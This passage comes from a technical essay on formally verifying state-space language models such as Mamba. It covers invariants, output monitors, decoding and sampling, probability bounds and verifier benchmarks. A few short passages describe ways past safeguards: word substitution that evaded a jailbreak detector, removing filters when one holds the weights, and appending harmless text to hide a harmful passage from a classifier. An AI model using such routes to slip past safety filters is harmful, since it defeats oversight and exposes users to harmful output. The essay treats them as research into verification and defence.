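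The correct test uses the eigenvalues of |A|, the factors by which the matrix stretches certain directions. The widths stay bounded if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, and this condition is also necessary if every state entry receives some perturbation. No eigenvalue can exceed the row-sum norm, so a norm below 1 guarantees bounded widths, but a norm of 1.091 does not show that the widths grow. The experiments do not settle whether they do. In one test at δ = 0.0001, the certified share for the classifier without the penalty falls to zero by 32 words. In another test at the same δ, it is still 42% at 64 words and then levels off, which is hard to reconcile with exponential growth.

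The formal guarantee also covers only this small classifier, not the larger detector Thapliyal trained to catch jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model). An attacker with access to the larger detector's weights evaded it on all 30 plainly worded harmful prompts in the test by replacing individual words. Such attacks failed when the request was inside a longer jailbreak template.

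### Boxes, discs and rotation

The paper also describes the ranges as exact, but whether they are depends on the choice of template. Let A have the rows (0.6, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.6). A rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees and shrinks its length to about 85%, so every old perturbation fades. But the entries of |A| are all 0.6, and its largest eigenvalue is 1.2, so the ranges grow by at least 20% a step even though the system is stable.

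The next table shows the effect if each step can add up to δ to either value. All figures are multiples of δ.

| Steps | Half-width of the box | Radius of a disc | True largest deviation of either value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 26 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 45,497 | 9.3 | 7.9 |

Each new box is the smallest one that contains the rotated old box plus the new perturbation. The old box has corners that no run can reach, but rotation moves these corners outwards and the next box must still contain them. A disc looks the same after any rotation, so at each step it only shrinks by 15% and then grows by the new perturbation. Its radius therefore never exceeds 9.4δ.

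If the matrix is fixed, a verifier does not even need templates, because the classifier's final score is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and adding up the absolute values of the weights gives its exact range. Thapliyal notes as a limitation that a tighter method might certify more comments, which would be impossible if the boxes were exact.

Mamba's own transitions are positive numbers that act on each entry separately, without rotation, so boxes suit them. Mamba-3 uses complex transition factors, which rotate a pair of values as they shrink it, so the theorem on two runs does not apply to it. Humphries and Midgley name this extension as a next step. A state bound seems achievable with a disc as the template. Suppose a step multiplies the state's length by α < 1, rotates the state by any angle and adds an input term. If a disc of radius R centred at zero contains the old state, it also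 contains the new one as long as the input term is no longer than (1 − α)R. A proof for Mamba-3 would have to show that its actual input term, which also involves the previous token, stays within this limit.

For some fixed-state models, no template gives a bounded invariant that holds for arbitrary inputs. In DeltaNet with β_t = 1, each step replaces the value the memory returns for the current key with the new value and leaves the rest of the memory unchanged. Suppose one row of the memory matrix starts at zero and each new key is at right angles to the current row. The memory then returns 0 for that key, so the step adds the full key to the row. With keys of length 1 and values of 1, the row has length √t after t tokens, which is 10 after 100 tokens and 100 after 10,000. This unlimited growth comes from the added keys, since the transition itself never lengthens the row. A decay factor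 such as the one in Gated DeltaNet prevents it if the factor always stays below a fixed number less than 1.

### What stability proofs hold fixed

A selective model chooses a new transition at every token, and a sequence of individually harmless transitions can make the state grow. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) reduces any state to zero if the model applies it twice, and so does its transpose, with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). But if the model alternates between them, the state can grow fourfold every two steps. Cao and colleagues give this danger as a reason to analyse selective models separately from time-invariant ones. Mamba avoids this kind of growth because its transitions never mix the state's entries.

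Several groups have proved that Mamba is stable in some sense, under different assumptions. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) showed in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* that the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small difference between two states grows over a long run, is never positive. Such differences therefore do not grow exponentially. Their analysis keeps Δ_t, B_t and C_t at the values of the original run. A different token would change all three, so the result does not cover a change of text. The result also does not bound the state itself, since a counter with a transition factor of 1 has an exponent of exactly 0 but can grow without limit.

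Cao and colleagues let the timescale vary with the input. They treat the states as samples, taken at uneven intervals, from one continuous system with a fixed matrix A. If that system is stable and the inputs stay within a known range, the state remains bounded. They consider one layer without normalisation, so they must assume the range of the inputs, whereas the calculation of M derives it from the weights. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026), which concerns Mamba networks inside a controller, reports the same kind of stability for the recurrence but leaves a full analysis of the network, with its convolution and gates, to later work.

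Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, separate the signal that selects the coefficients from the input that drives the state. In Mamba, both come from the same token. A condition that holds for every combination of the two signals still holds when they coincide, but it may be stricter than necessary. Their main structural results assume a single quadratic energy function that works for every selection the model can make. Geometrically, this is an ellipsoid template, which can accommodate rotation. If the system also loses energy at a steady rate, its state decays exponentially once the driving input stops.

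Zubić and Scaramuzza do not claim that trained Mamba models satisfy this assumption. They turned it into a training penalty and tested it on a forecasting model that contains a Mamba component, using seven datasets and four forecast lengths. In all 28 combinations, the penalty reduced violations of the energy condition, by about 92% on average, and raised the forecasting error by less than 0.018%. The penalty checks the condition only at the tokens it samples, so the result does not prove that the condition holds for all inputs. The penalty also did not make forecasts more accurate on corrupted data.

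A stability theorem establishes that the state stays in some bounded region, but that region may include bad states. This happens in the fixed-state toy model from the comparison with transformers. Its update is also a weighted average, of values no larger than 1, so the state stays between 0 and 1 at every length. That interval includes states from which the model emits each of its three tokens, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them. The proof that b never appears after the prompt "b a" used the interval from 0 to 0.25, which is an invariant only because the model's choice of token determines the next input. The stability theorems and the weighted-average invariant allow any input at every step, so they cannot produce this smaller interval.

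## From a bound on the state to a guarantee about the text

Premise 4 is that a bound on the state gives a guarantee about the text. A verifier can write the desired property of the text as a monitor, like the three-state one for quotations, and then look for an invariant of the monitor and the model together.

### A monitor beside the model

A monitor is a finite automaton that reads the tokens one at a time and enters a permanent bad state as soon as the text breaks the property.

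The manufacturing planner that Spieker and colleagues tested must follow an ordering rule. Each plan starts with exactly one primary operation, which gives the part its shape, followed by any number of secondary operations and then any number of finishing operations. Spieker and colleagues checked this rule on completed plans, but the following monitor can check it token by token.

| Monitor state | After a primary token | After a secondary token | After a finishing token |
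|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Refining | Bad | Bad |
| Refining | Bad | Refining | Finishing |
| Finishing | Bad | Bad | Finishing |

One output can list several alternative plans, so the marker that ends a plan returns the monitor to Waiting unless the monitor is already in Bad.

As in the finite-state search, the verifier works with combined states (h, q), where h is the model's memory and q is the monitor's state. A set I of combined states proves the property if it meets three conditions.

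1. For every memory h that a permitted prompt can produce, I contains h paired with the monitor's starting state.
2. From any state in I, every token that the decoding rule can pick leads to another state in I.
3. The monitor is not in its bad state anywhere in I.

Hosseini and colleagues use the same conditions for agents, with the environment in place of the monitor. Their specifications refer only to the environment, not to the agent's memory, just as a property of text refers only to the tokens.

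The second condition depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding divides the possible memories into regions, one for each token. A solver searches I for a state (h, q) in which token v has the highest score. If there is no such state, the model never picks v while the monitor is in state q.

Some monitors, such as the state-space models that Alsmann and Lange build from temporal-logic formulas, can also be built into the model. These monitors process the text backwards because the formulas refer to later tokens and a recurrence can only store information about tokens it has already processed. If the rule refers to earlier tokens instead, the same construction can process the text forwards. The model and monitor then form one slightly larger state-space model, so the verifier doesn't have to handle the monitor separately.

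### A two-token example

Consider a model whose entire memory is one number h, which it updates by

h′ = 0.9h + 0.1c,

where c is 0.5 for token a and 1 for token b. The memory starts at 0. Greedy decoding emits b when h is above 0.8, and a otherwise. The property to prove is that b never appears in the generated text. The monitor has two states, Clean and Bad, and moves to Bad at the first b.

The update is a weighted average, as in the Mamba cell Humphries and Midgley analyse, but its transition factor is fixed at 0.9. Their data-free bound limits h to the range from 0 to 1. That range includes values above 0.8, so the bound cannot rule out b. No sharper data-free bound would help, because it would have to hold for every input, and a long enough string of b's brings h arbitrarily close to 1.

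The closed-loop proof uses the fact that the model's outputs become its inputs. Let I contain every state in which h is at most 0.8 and the monitor is in Clean.

1. The run starts with h = 0 and the monitor in Clean, which is in I.
2. If h is at most 0.8, the model emits a. The monitor stays in Clean, and the new memory is at most 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.77.
3. The monitor is never in Bad within I.

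The model therefore never emits b, at any length. The second step leaves a margin of 0.03, so rounding errors smaller than that do not affect the proof.

A search with the template "h is at most k" finds this invariant easily, because every k from 0.5 to 0.8 works. If k is smaller, the a's eventually push the memory past the bound, and if it is larger, the set includes memories that produce b. But in exact arithmetic, both searches that Hosseini and colleagues use would fail here. The outward search finds a new value at every step, starting with 0, 0.05 and 0.095 and approaching 0.5. The inward search starts with every memory from 0 to 1 and can never discard h = 1, because the model emits b there, which keeps the memory at 1.

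Other properties need an invariant that links the memory to the monitor. Suppose the claim is that the model never emits a after it has emitted b. The monitor's three states are now "no b yet", "b seen" and "Bad". The invariant allows any memory before the first b and requires h to be above 0.8 after it. It is inductive because the model emits b only when h is above 0.8, and the new memory is then above 0.82. A range for h alone could not prove this claim, since both tokens are possible somewhere between 0 and 1.

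### Which prompts the proof covers

A prompt changes the memory before generation starts. From a memory of 0, a prompt of n b's brings h to 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.794 after fifteen and 0.815 after sixteen. After sixteen b's, the model emits b forever. If the prompt begins with a long run of a's, they bring the memory close to 0.5, and nine b's are then enough to bring it to 0.806.

The guarantee that b never appears therefore needs a condition on the prompt. One that works is that the prompt contains at most eight b's, whatever its length and order. To prove this, the verifier pairs the memory with a count k of the b's so far and uses the invariant

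h ≤ 1 − 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ.

An a leaves k unchanged and moves h towards 0.5, which never breaks the bound. A b raises k by 1 and turns the bound for k into exactly the bound for k + 1. With k = 8, the memory is at most 0.785, so generation starts inside I.

The same invariant covers a conversation in which the user and the model take turns. The model adds only a's, so the proof holds as long as the user sends at most eight b's in the whole conversation. A limit of eight b's per message would not be enough. If a user sends a long run of a's and then eight b's, the model replies with a single a, and the user sends another eight b's, the memory reaches about 0.90.

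The claim that a never follows b needs no condition on the prompt, because its invariant accepts any starting memory. A data-free bound doesn't need one either. For most other properties, the verifier must describe the permitted prompts precisely, and the deployed software must reject all others.

### Sampling

All of this assumes greedy decoding. Under unrestricted sampling the model can produce any finite string, including one that breaks the property, so no safety property that rules something out holds with certainty. (Rounding creates exceptions. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero.)

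Unrestricted sampling also removes the advantage of the closed loop. In the two-token model, sampling could produce sixteen b's in a row, so the model can reach every memory that an outsider could produce by choosing its inputs. The only remaining bound is the data-free interval from 0 to 1.

Greedy decoding avoids the problem but is not always the best way to use a model. Spieker and colleagues calculated this for the version of their planner trained on 1% of the data. Greedy decoding gave the correct plan for 47% of parts. Ten draws at temperature 0.5 included the correct plan 56% of the time. (Temperature is a number that divides the scores before the softmax, so a low value favours the likeliest tokens.)

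Truncated sampling discards unlikely tokens, then draws at random from the rest. For example, *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* keeps only tokens among the k most probable, up to a chosen total probability. A proof for such a process applies to a deployed model only if the model's sampler truncates in the same way. The invariant must also hold for every token that remains.

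To see the effect on the two-token model, suppose the score of b exceeds that of a by 50(h − 0.8), so that greedy decoding works as before. At temperature T, the probability of b is then

1 / (1 + e^(−50(h − 0.8)/T)).

The sampler discards any token with a probability below 1%. Every limit in the next table except the last gives an invariant by the same argument as before. The third column shows how many b's the prompt may contain for the proof to cover every arrangement of tokens.

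| Decoding rule | b is possible only if h is above about | b's allowed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.8 | 8 |
| 1% cut, temperature 1 | 0.708 | 5 |
| 1% cut, temperature 2 | 0.616 | 2 |
| 1% cut, temperature 3 | 0.524 | 0 |
| 1% cut, temperature 4 | 0.432 | no guarantee for any prompt |

At temperature 4, even a run of a's brings the memory close to 0.5, where the cut does not remove b. Whether b is removed also depends on the type of cut. A sampler that always keeps the two most probable tokens would never discard b, however unlikely it was.

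Temperature has a similar effect on real models. For versions of the planner trained on 30% and 70% of the data, Spieker and colleagues certified that, at temperatures up to 1, at least 97% of parts get a correctly ordered plan with probability 90% or more. At 1.3, the certified share dropped sharply. The method counts every path it prunes as unproven, and more paths fall below its pruning threshold at higher temperatures, so the drop does not show that the plans were out of order. Nazeri and colleagues sampled a language model's answers to one prompt and found no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.

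### Bounding the probability instead

A third option is to give up certainty and bound the probability of a violation. Suppose that, if the property has held so far, the next token breaks it with probability at most 10⁻⁶. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the chance of a violation over 10⁵ tokens is at most 10⁵ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.1, even if the steps aren't independent.

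An invariant can supply the bound for a single token. In the two-token model at temperature 1 with no cut and no prompt, h stays below 0.5 as long as the text contains only a's. The probability of b is then at most 1/(1 + e¹⁵), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so the chance of any b in 10⁵ tokens is at most about 0.03. In a larger vocabulary, harmless but unlikely tokens can also take the memory out of the invariant set, so the bound for each step must cover the total probability of leaving the set, not just the probability of a forbidden token.

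The union bound grows with length, so a bound of 10⁻⁶ per token becomes useless at a million tokens. The actual risk also grows with length. In the two-token model, the probability of b settles near 3 × 10⁻⁷, so b is certain to appear eventually, after an average of more than three million tokens.

A guarantee for every length is still possible if the text tends to end. Suppose that, from every state in the invariant set, the next token is the end-of-text marker with probability at least e and leads out of the set with probability at most p. The expected number of steps inside the set is then at most 1/e, so the chance of ever leaving it is at most p/e. With p = 10⁻⁶ and e = 0.001, this bound is one in a thousand, with no limit on the length of the text. The verifier would also have to prove that e is a valid lower bound.

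Researchers have so far obtained such bounds for large language models by exploring possible responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to one prompt satisfies a property. It builds a tree of possible responses and repeats three steps.

1. Pick the unresolved text with the highest probability.
2. If the text is incomplete, run the model on it once and add every possible next token to the tree.
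3. If the text is complete, check whether it satisfies the property.

The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that passed the check, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed. Both bounds hold no matter when the program stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other method that extends one text per model run can resolve every text above a given probability in fewer runs.

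They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Most prompts came with system prompts designed to elicit bad responses. They call a prompt safe if the model's response has at least a 90% probability of satisfying the property, and risky otherwise. On toxicity, they certified 93 prompts as risky and 74 as safe for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, and could not decide the other 133. For Llama-3.3-70B, they certified 279 as risky and 1 as safe, and could not decide the other 20. Across the five models, the number of toxicity prompts they certified as risky was 7.6 times the number certified by a method based on plain sampling, and they used fewer model runs.

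These results cover much larger models than any invariant proof described so far, but their guarantees are weaker. A "safe" prompt may still produce a toxic response almost one time in ten. The responses were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, depending on the task, and the bounds apply only at temperature 1. The computation required grows with the number of likely partial responses, which increases with length. In the two-token model, this method would need another model run for each additional a, whereas a single check of the invariant covers all of them.

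The bounds also apply to only one prompt at a time. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled them at random from a large set and calculated a confidence interval. In the privacy task, a response fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses leaked from the energy company Enron. For each of the five models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts lead the model to reveal such an address with a probability above 10%. A statistical result like this can cover a very large set of prompts, but it doesn't show that any particular untested prompt is safe.

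### Masking forbidden tokens

If a monitor can express a property, a developer can enforce it without verifying the model. The decoder runs the monitor during generation and gives zero probability to every token that would lead to the bad state. It must also avoid monitor states from which every continuation is bad. The developer can find these in advance by searching the monitor alone. This works for any architecture, including transformers, and for any prompt. For properties such as "b never appears", it is much easier than finding an invariant.

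Wadhwa and colleagues reply that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its filters and constraints. Their bounds apply to the model's unmodified probabilities, so they do not depend on a mask. An invariant proof for greedy decoding is less robust, because someone who can remove a mask can also switch to sampling or enter a prompt that the proof excludes, such as sixteen b's. The reply therefore supports only proofs that hold for all prompts and for the full distribution, which are the hardest to obtain.

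A better reason to verify a masked model is to find out how much the mask changes the output. In the two-token model, suppose the decoder masks b and accepts any prompt. The memory is then below 1 when generation begins, and each forced a brings it closer to 0.5. After five a's it is at most 0.795, low enough that the model would choose a without the mask. The mask therefore changes at most the first five tokens of any output.

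Obeying the rule also doesn't prove that the text is good. The most probable violation that Spieker and colleagues found in the 1% version of their planner begins with grinding, a finishing operation. A mask would forbid grinding as the first operation and raise the probabilities of the remaining tokens in proportion, but this might produce a different wrong plan. In their calculation for this version, ten draws at temperature 0.5 almost always included a plan in the right order, but included the correct plan 56% of the time.

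Masking also cannot easily enforce properties that compare two texts, such as the requirement that changing an applicant's name in the prompt must not change the model's answer. A monitor reads only one text, so checking this requirement would mean generating an answer for every name. A verifier can instead pair two copies of the model and look for an invariant of both memories, such as a limit on how far apart they can get. Humphries and Midgley's theorem on two runs is a step in this direction, but it covers only a single cell and not the choice of tokens.

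### Properties without a formal statement

The properties people care about most, such as harmlessness and truth, have no agreed definition in terms of tokens or states. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this for harmfulness, noting that every evaluation has to choose some checkable criterion and that their guarantees are relative to that choice. One such criterion is the list of leaked addresses, which a monitor can check exactly. For insecure code they use pattern-matching rules, and for toxicity the score of a neural classifier.

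The checkable criterion can differ greatly from the intended property. Spieker and colleagues also tested a model that writes chemical formulas as strings. It is easy to check whether a string is complete, but a complete string may describe an impossible molecule. For the 90 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, complete strings had an average probability of 25% and valid molecules 8%, so about two thirds of the probability of complete strings went to invalid ones. A standard chemistry program could measure this difference, but no comparable test exists for harmfulness. Spieker and colleagues note that even the chemistry program is not, strictly speaking, a formal specification.

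A learned classifier could serve as the monitor. If it is a fixed-state model, like Thapliyal's toxicity classifier with its eight state entries, the combined state still has a constant dimension and the three conditions still make sense. The proof would then show that the classifier never flags the generated text, but it would not cover harmful text that the classifier misses. The classifier's approximation errors would also make a tight invariant harder to find.

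A verifier could also state the property in terms of the model's internal values. Nazeri and colleagues average these values separately over harmful and harmless answers and use the difference as a direction associated with harm. Invariants can prove claims such as "the state never moves further than this in the harmful direction", but the link between the direction and actual harm is only empirical. Nazeri and colleagues use the direction only to decide which responses to explore first, so a poorly chosen direction weakens their lower bound but never makes it wrong. If the direction were the specification, a poor choice would result in a valid proof of the wrong property.

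Safety properties also fit some of these concerns badly, because a violation is permanent. Under Wadhwa and colleagues' toxicity criterion, a response fails if any prefix of it scores as toxic, so a response that quotes an insult to condemn it could fail. The same problem arises with truth, since a text may state a falsehood and then correct it. Truth also depends on facts outside the text, so a true sentence can become false while the model's weights and the proof stay the same.

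## The size gap between verified recurrent networks and language models

A precise property is useful only if proving it is feasible, which is the first half of premise 5. The two-token example has one memory value, and the networks for which Hosseini and colleagues proved claims without a time limit have 32 memory units. Mamba-130M, the smallest Mamba in Gu and Dao's comparison, carries 700,416 values from one token to the next, including 589,824 state entries.

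### The cost of one inductive check

A memory of this size has too many possible states to visit one by one. A machine that visited a trillion states per second would need 213 days to go through every state of a memory with four 16-bit values, and about 38,000 years if the memory had a fifth value.

A symbolic check covers a whole region of memories, so the computation it needs depends on the formula for one token step. In Mamba-130M, this formula contains about 1.84 million products of two quantities that both vary. Each state entry contributes three (decay times old state, input times B_t, and state times C_t), and each of the 36,864 channels contributes two. The formula also contains an exponential for each state entry. Enclosing each product with the standard four inequalities takes about 7.4 million inequalities in total. Tighter enclosures require splitting each product into cases.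 For one product of two values between 0 and 1, a 16 × 16 grid reduces the error to about 0.001 but creates 256 cases.

The vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens is less of a problem, because a verifier can fix the latest token and check each case separately. At 100 seconds per case, all the cases would take 58 days on one machine or 14 hours on a hundred. But a verifier might not settle a case that quickly, and a search for an invariant has to repeat the check for every candidate it tries.

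Humphries and Midgley analysed an order-book model with 4,096 state entries, 1/144 as many as Mamba-130M. Even at that size, their bounds for arbitrary inputs were very loose.

### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, gives a good picture of the state of the art. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on 3,373 instances in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline tool, settled 1,551.

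People who propose benchmarks choose networks that the tools have some chance of handling, so the 94% figure is not a success rate for neural networks in general. The vision-transformer benchmark, for example, uses few layers and attention heads. It also replaces layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training.

The largest of these networks, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, about as many as Mamba-130M. It has been a benchmark since 2022, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same maximum network size. But the difficulty of a proof also depends on how many values can vary, how far they can vary and what the property is. The next table compares some of the benchmarks with one step of Mamba-130M.

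| Network | Parameters | Values that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | small pixel changes do not change the label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | small pixel changes do not change the label |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | the image shows a car at the requested distance |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | rewording does not change the label |
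| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | no step leaves the safe region |
| Mamba-130M, for comparison | 130 million | 700,416 | no step leaves the candidate invariant |

The safety certificates come closest to what a proof about text would need, because the verifier has to show that a region is invariant throughout a bounded state space, not just near one example. But these systems have at most six state variables.

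None of the 25 benchmarks in the organisers' overview uses a recurrent or state-space network, although a few newer benchmarks have no description yet. α,β-CROWN and another leading tool, PyRAT, both accept recurrent networks and transformers, so software support is not the main obstacle. The competition's new specification language also allows properties that involve several copies of a network, which a verifier would need to compare answers to two prompts.

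Formal results exist for much larger language models, but they don't rely on reasoning about ranges of internal values. Wadhwa and colleagues obtained their bounds for a 70-billion-parameter model by running it on actual text, one prompt at a time. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT, works towards set-based verification of large GPT models.

Writing a specialised verifier may also be getting easier. Two people at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It came second in 2026, with 3,108 instances settled.

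### Why bounds lose precision in deep models

The best tools in the competition combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound, which works roughly as follows.

1. Bound each neuron from above and below by linear functions of the network's inputs.
2. At a nonlinear operation, replace the curve with one line above it and one below it.
3. Use the linear functions to calculate the range of the output.
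4. If this range is too wide to settle the question, split the range of an input or a neuron in two and repeat the calculation for each half.

Linear functions preserve relationships between values that are lost when each value's range is tracked separately. For example, a layer that turns p and q into p + q and p − q gives 2p and 2q when applied twice. If p and q lie between −1 and 1, the true results lie between −2 and 2, but tracking separate ranges gives −2 to 2 after one layer and −4 to 4 after two. After 24 layers, the separate ranges are 4,096 times too wide, while the linear functions are still exact.

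This advantage shrinks at nonlinear operations, where the error depends on how wide the ranges are. When two quantities are multiplied, the error of the standard enclosure can reach a quarter of the product of their ranges' widths. If both quantities can vary by only 1/255 in either direction, the size of the pixel changes in the vision-transformer benchmark, the error is about 16,000 times smaller than for ranges of width 1. Each error also widens the ranges that enter the next layer, which increases the errors there, so wide ranges quickly become useless while small ones can stay accurate through many layers. An invariant has to cover every memory the model might have, so its ranges are usually wide from the start.

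Normalisation limits how wide the ranges can get, but a range at that limit contains no information from the lower blocks, and the verifier needs that information to show which tokens the model can choose.

Splitting helps most when there are few variables. Halving the range of each of six variables gives 64 boxes. Doing the same for the order-book model's 4,096 state entries gives 2^4096 boxes, a number with 1,234 digits, so a verifier can split only a small selection of the entries.

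### Cheaper proofs

The data-free state intervals take little compute because Mamba's diagonal transitions let a verifier bound each entry separately, without a solver. Computing all 589,824 intervals for Mamba-130M should take about as much work as running the model for a few tokens, but the intervals are too wide to exclude particular tokens.

A variant of this calculation can use the closed loop:

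1. Choose a set S of tokens that the prompt may contain and that the model may generate.
2. Compute the state intervals on the assumption that every input token belongs to S. In the first block, this replaces the general bound on normalised vectors with the actual embeddings of the tokens in S.
3. Check that every token outside S always scores lower than some token in S.

If the check succeeds, greedy decoding never produces a token outside S, at any length, by the same argument as in the two-token example. Each attempt takes little compute, but with 24 blocks the score ranges would probably overlap unless the excluded tokens were very unlikely.

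Another option is to train the model to be easier to verify. Certified training adds a penalty for loose bounds to the usual training objective. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the test images kept their correct label when each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

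Larger networks can remain hard to verify even after such training. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified share fell to 60.3%. The share of proof attempts that timed out after 1,000 seconds rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. The tradeoff could be quite different for a language model, but these figures show that certified training does not remove the conflict between size and verifiability.

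### Verifying a small classifier instead

Developers can also leave the language model unverified and verify a small classifier that screens its text. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are examples. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical queries. An unverified encoder, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a vector. The benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the vectors of a set of generated rewordings of a sentence. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the encoder, so a new rewording whose vector falls outside the box could still get the wrong label.

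A small recurrent classifier that reads tokens directly would not have this gap, because its possible inputs are the known embeddings of the vocabulary. Thapliyal's toxicity classifier has eight state entries, close to the size of the control systems in the competition. A verifier could also use an invariant to check, for text of any length, whether an attacker can hide a harmful passage from this classifier by adding harmless text after it. If the memory keeps 90% of its content at each step, only about 0.5% of the passage's effect remains after 50 tokens, so the warning may disappear. If the designer adds a state entry meant to stay high after a warning, a verifier can try to prove that no later text lowers it.

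The filter's inputs come from a language model that could write anything, so the proof is open-loop, and the amount of computation it takes does not depend on the size of that model. The proof does not cover harmful text that the filter misses, a limitation it shares with using a classifier as a monitor.

### Proofs that cover every set of weights

Some facts about Mamba are true whatever its weights are, so one proof covers models of every size. Proof assistants, which check each step of a mathematical argument, are well suited to such facts. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in the proof assistant Lean. LeanDojo's *State-space model proofs* covers two general results for Mamba-type layers.

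The first concerns the order of calculation. If one step turns h into a·h + b and the next turns the result into a′·h + b′, the two together multiply the original state by a′a and add a′b + b′. Steps can therefore be grouped in any way without changing the result, which lets graphics processors process many tokens of a prompt in parallel. An invariant proved for the step-by-step recurrence also applies to the parallel version in exact arithmetic, though rounding can make their results differ slightly.

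The second result is that later tokens cannot change earlier outputs. Neither result restricts what a particular model writes, since that depends on its weights.

TorchLean can also check bounds for a specific network. An outside verifier does the computationally intensive search, and Lean checks the resulting certificate against the same definition of the network that the user runs. George and colleagues want to prevent a proof from applying to the wrong program, which can happen if an export tool changes an operation or treats padding differently. Mamba has a discrepancy of this kind, because its released code uses a different input term from the original paper. TorchLean does not remove every such risk, since the proof does not cover the fast code for graphics processors. TorchLean's description of a network also has no loops, so the induction over tokens requires a separate theorem.

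Isabelle/HOL confirmed Humphries and Midgley's state invariant but not their theorem about two runs. The program that computes the intervals for a trained model has no formal proof, and it does not round its results outwards to allow for rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for all competing tools to produce machine-checkable proofs.

### Learning an automaton from the network

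Another approach is to learn a small finite automaton that imitates the network and then verify the automaton. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) does this for networks that accept or reject strings. It uses L*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

1. The learner runs the network on many strings and records which ones it accepts. It treats two beginnings as the same state if the network gives the same answers for every continuation tried so far.
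2. It builds an automaton from these states.
3. It compares the automaton with a rough division of the network's memory space into regions.
4. If the two disagree on a string, it runs the network on that string. If the automaton was wrong, the learner corrects it. If the division was wrong, the learner makes it finer.

When the procedure finds no more disagreements, the automaton may still differ from the network on strings that neither side has tried.

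In *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Khmelnitsky and colleagues direct the learning of an automaton towards a chosen property. At each stage, they check whether the current automaton can violate the property. If it can, they run the network on the violating string, which either confirms the violation or shows where the automaton is wrong. If it cannot, they compare the automaton with the network on random strings.

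Comparing the automaton and the network on random strings gives a statistical guarantee. If they agree on n strings, where n is at least ln(1/δ)/ε, then with confidence 1 − δ they disagree on at most a fraction ε of strings from the same distribution. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this takes 4,606 strings, though repeated tests on successive automata need more. The network could still break the property on up to one string in a thousand, and a sample of only short strings gives no information about long ones.

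Most of this procedure only requires running the network, so it could also work with a state-space model. But a large vocabulary is a problem because L* tries every token from every state. With 20 states, 50,000 tokens and 10 continuations, it needs about 10 million runs. Dividing a memory of 589,824 values into useful regions would be even harder.

An extracted automaton can also provide a candidate invariant. Each state of the automaton corresponds to a region of the network's memory, and a verifier can check whether every token takes the network from each region into the region of the automaton's next state. If this holds for all regions, and no region allows a violation, the check replaces the statistical guarantee with a proof for every length. It requires as much computation as any other inductive check, so it is feasible only for networks that current verifiers can handle.

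## What a model gives up by keeping a fixed state

Premise 5 also requires that the models that permit a proof are worth using, and by general measures of language modelling they are. Lahoti and colleagues trained several models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. The basic Mamba-3 averaged 56.4% on seven standard tests, compared with 55.4% for a transformer. The weaknesses of fixed-state models are in repeating earlier text exactly and keeping track of something that changes.

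### The limit on exact copying

A memory of S bits has 2^S possible states. When a model with this memory reads a text and then copies it using greedy decoding, the copy depends only on the state at the end of the text, so the model can produce at most 2^S different copies. With 10 bits of memory, it can correctly copy at most 1,024 of the 2,048 strings of 11 bits.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into a bound in *Repeat After Me*. If a model has S bits of state, its chance of perfectly copying a random text of L tokens from a vocabulary of D tokens is at most 2^S / D^L. Once D^L exceeds 2^S, each extra token divides this maximum by D. The bound applies to every fixed-state model, regardless of its parameter count or training.

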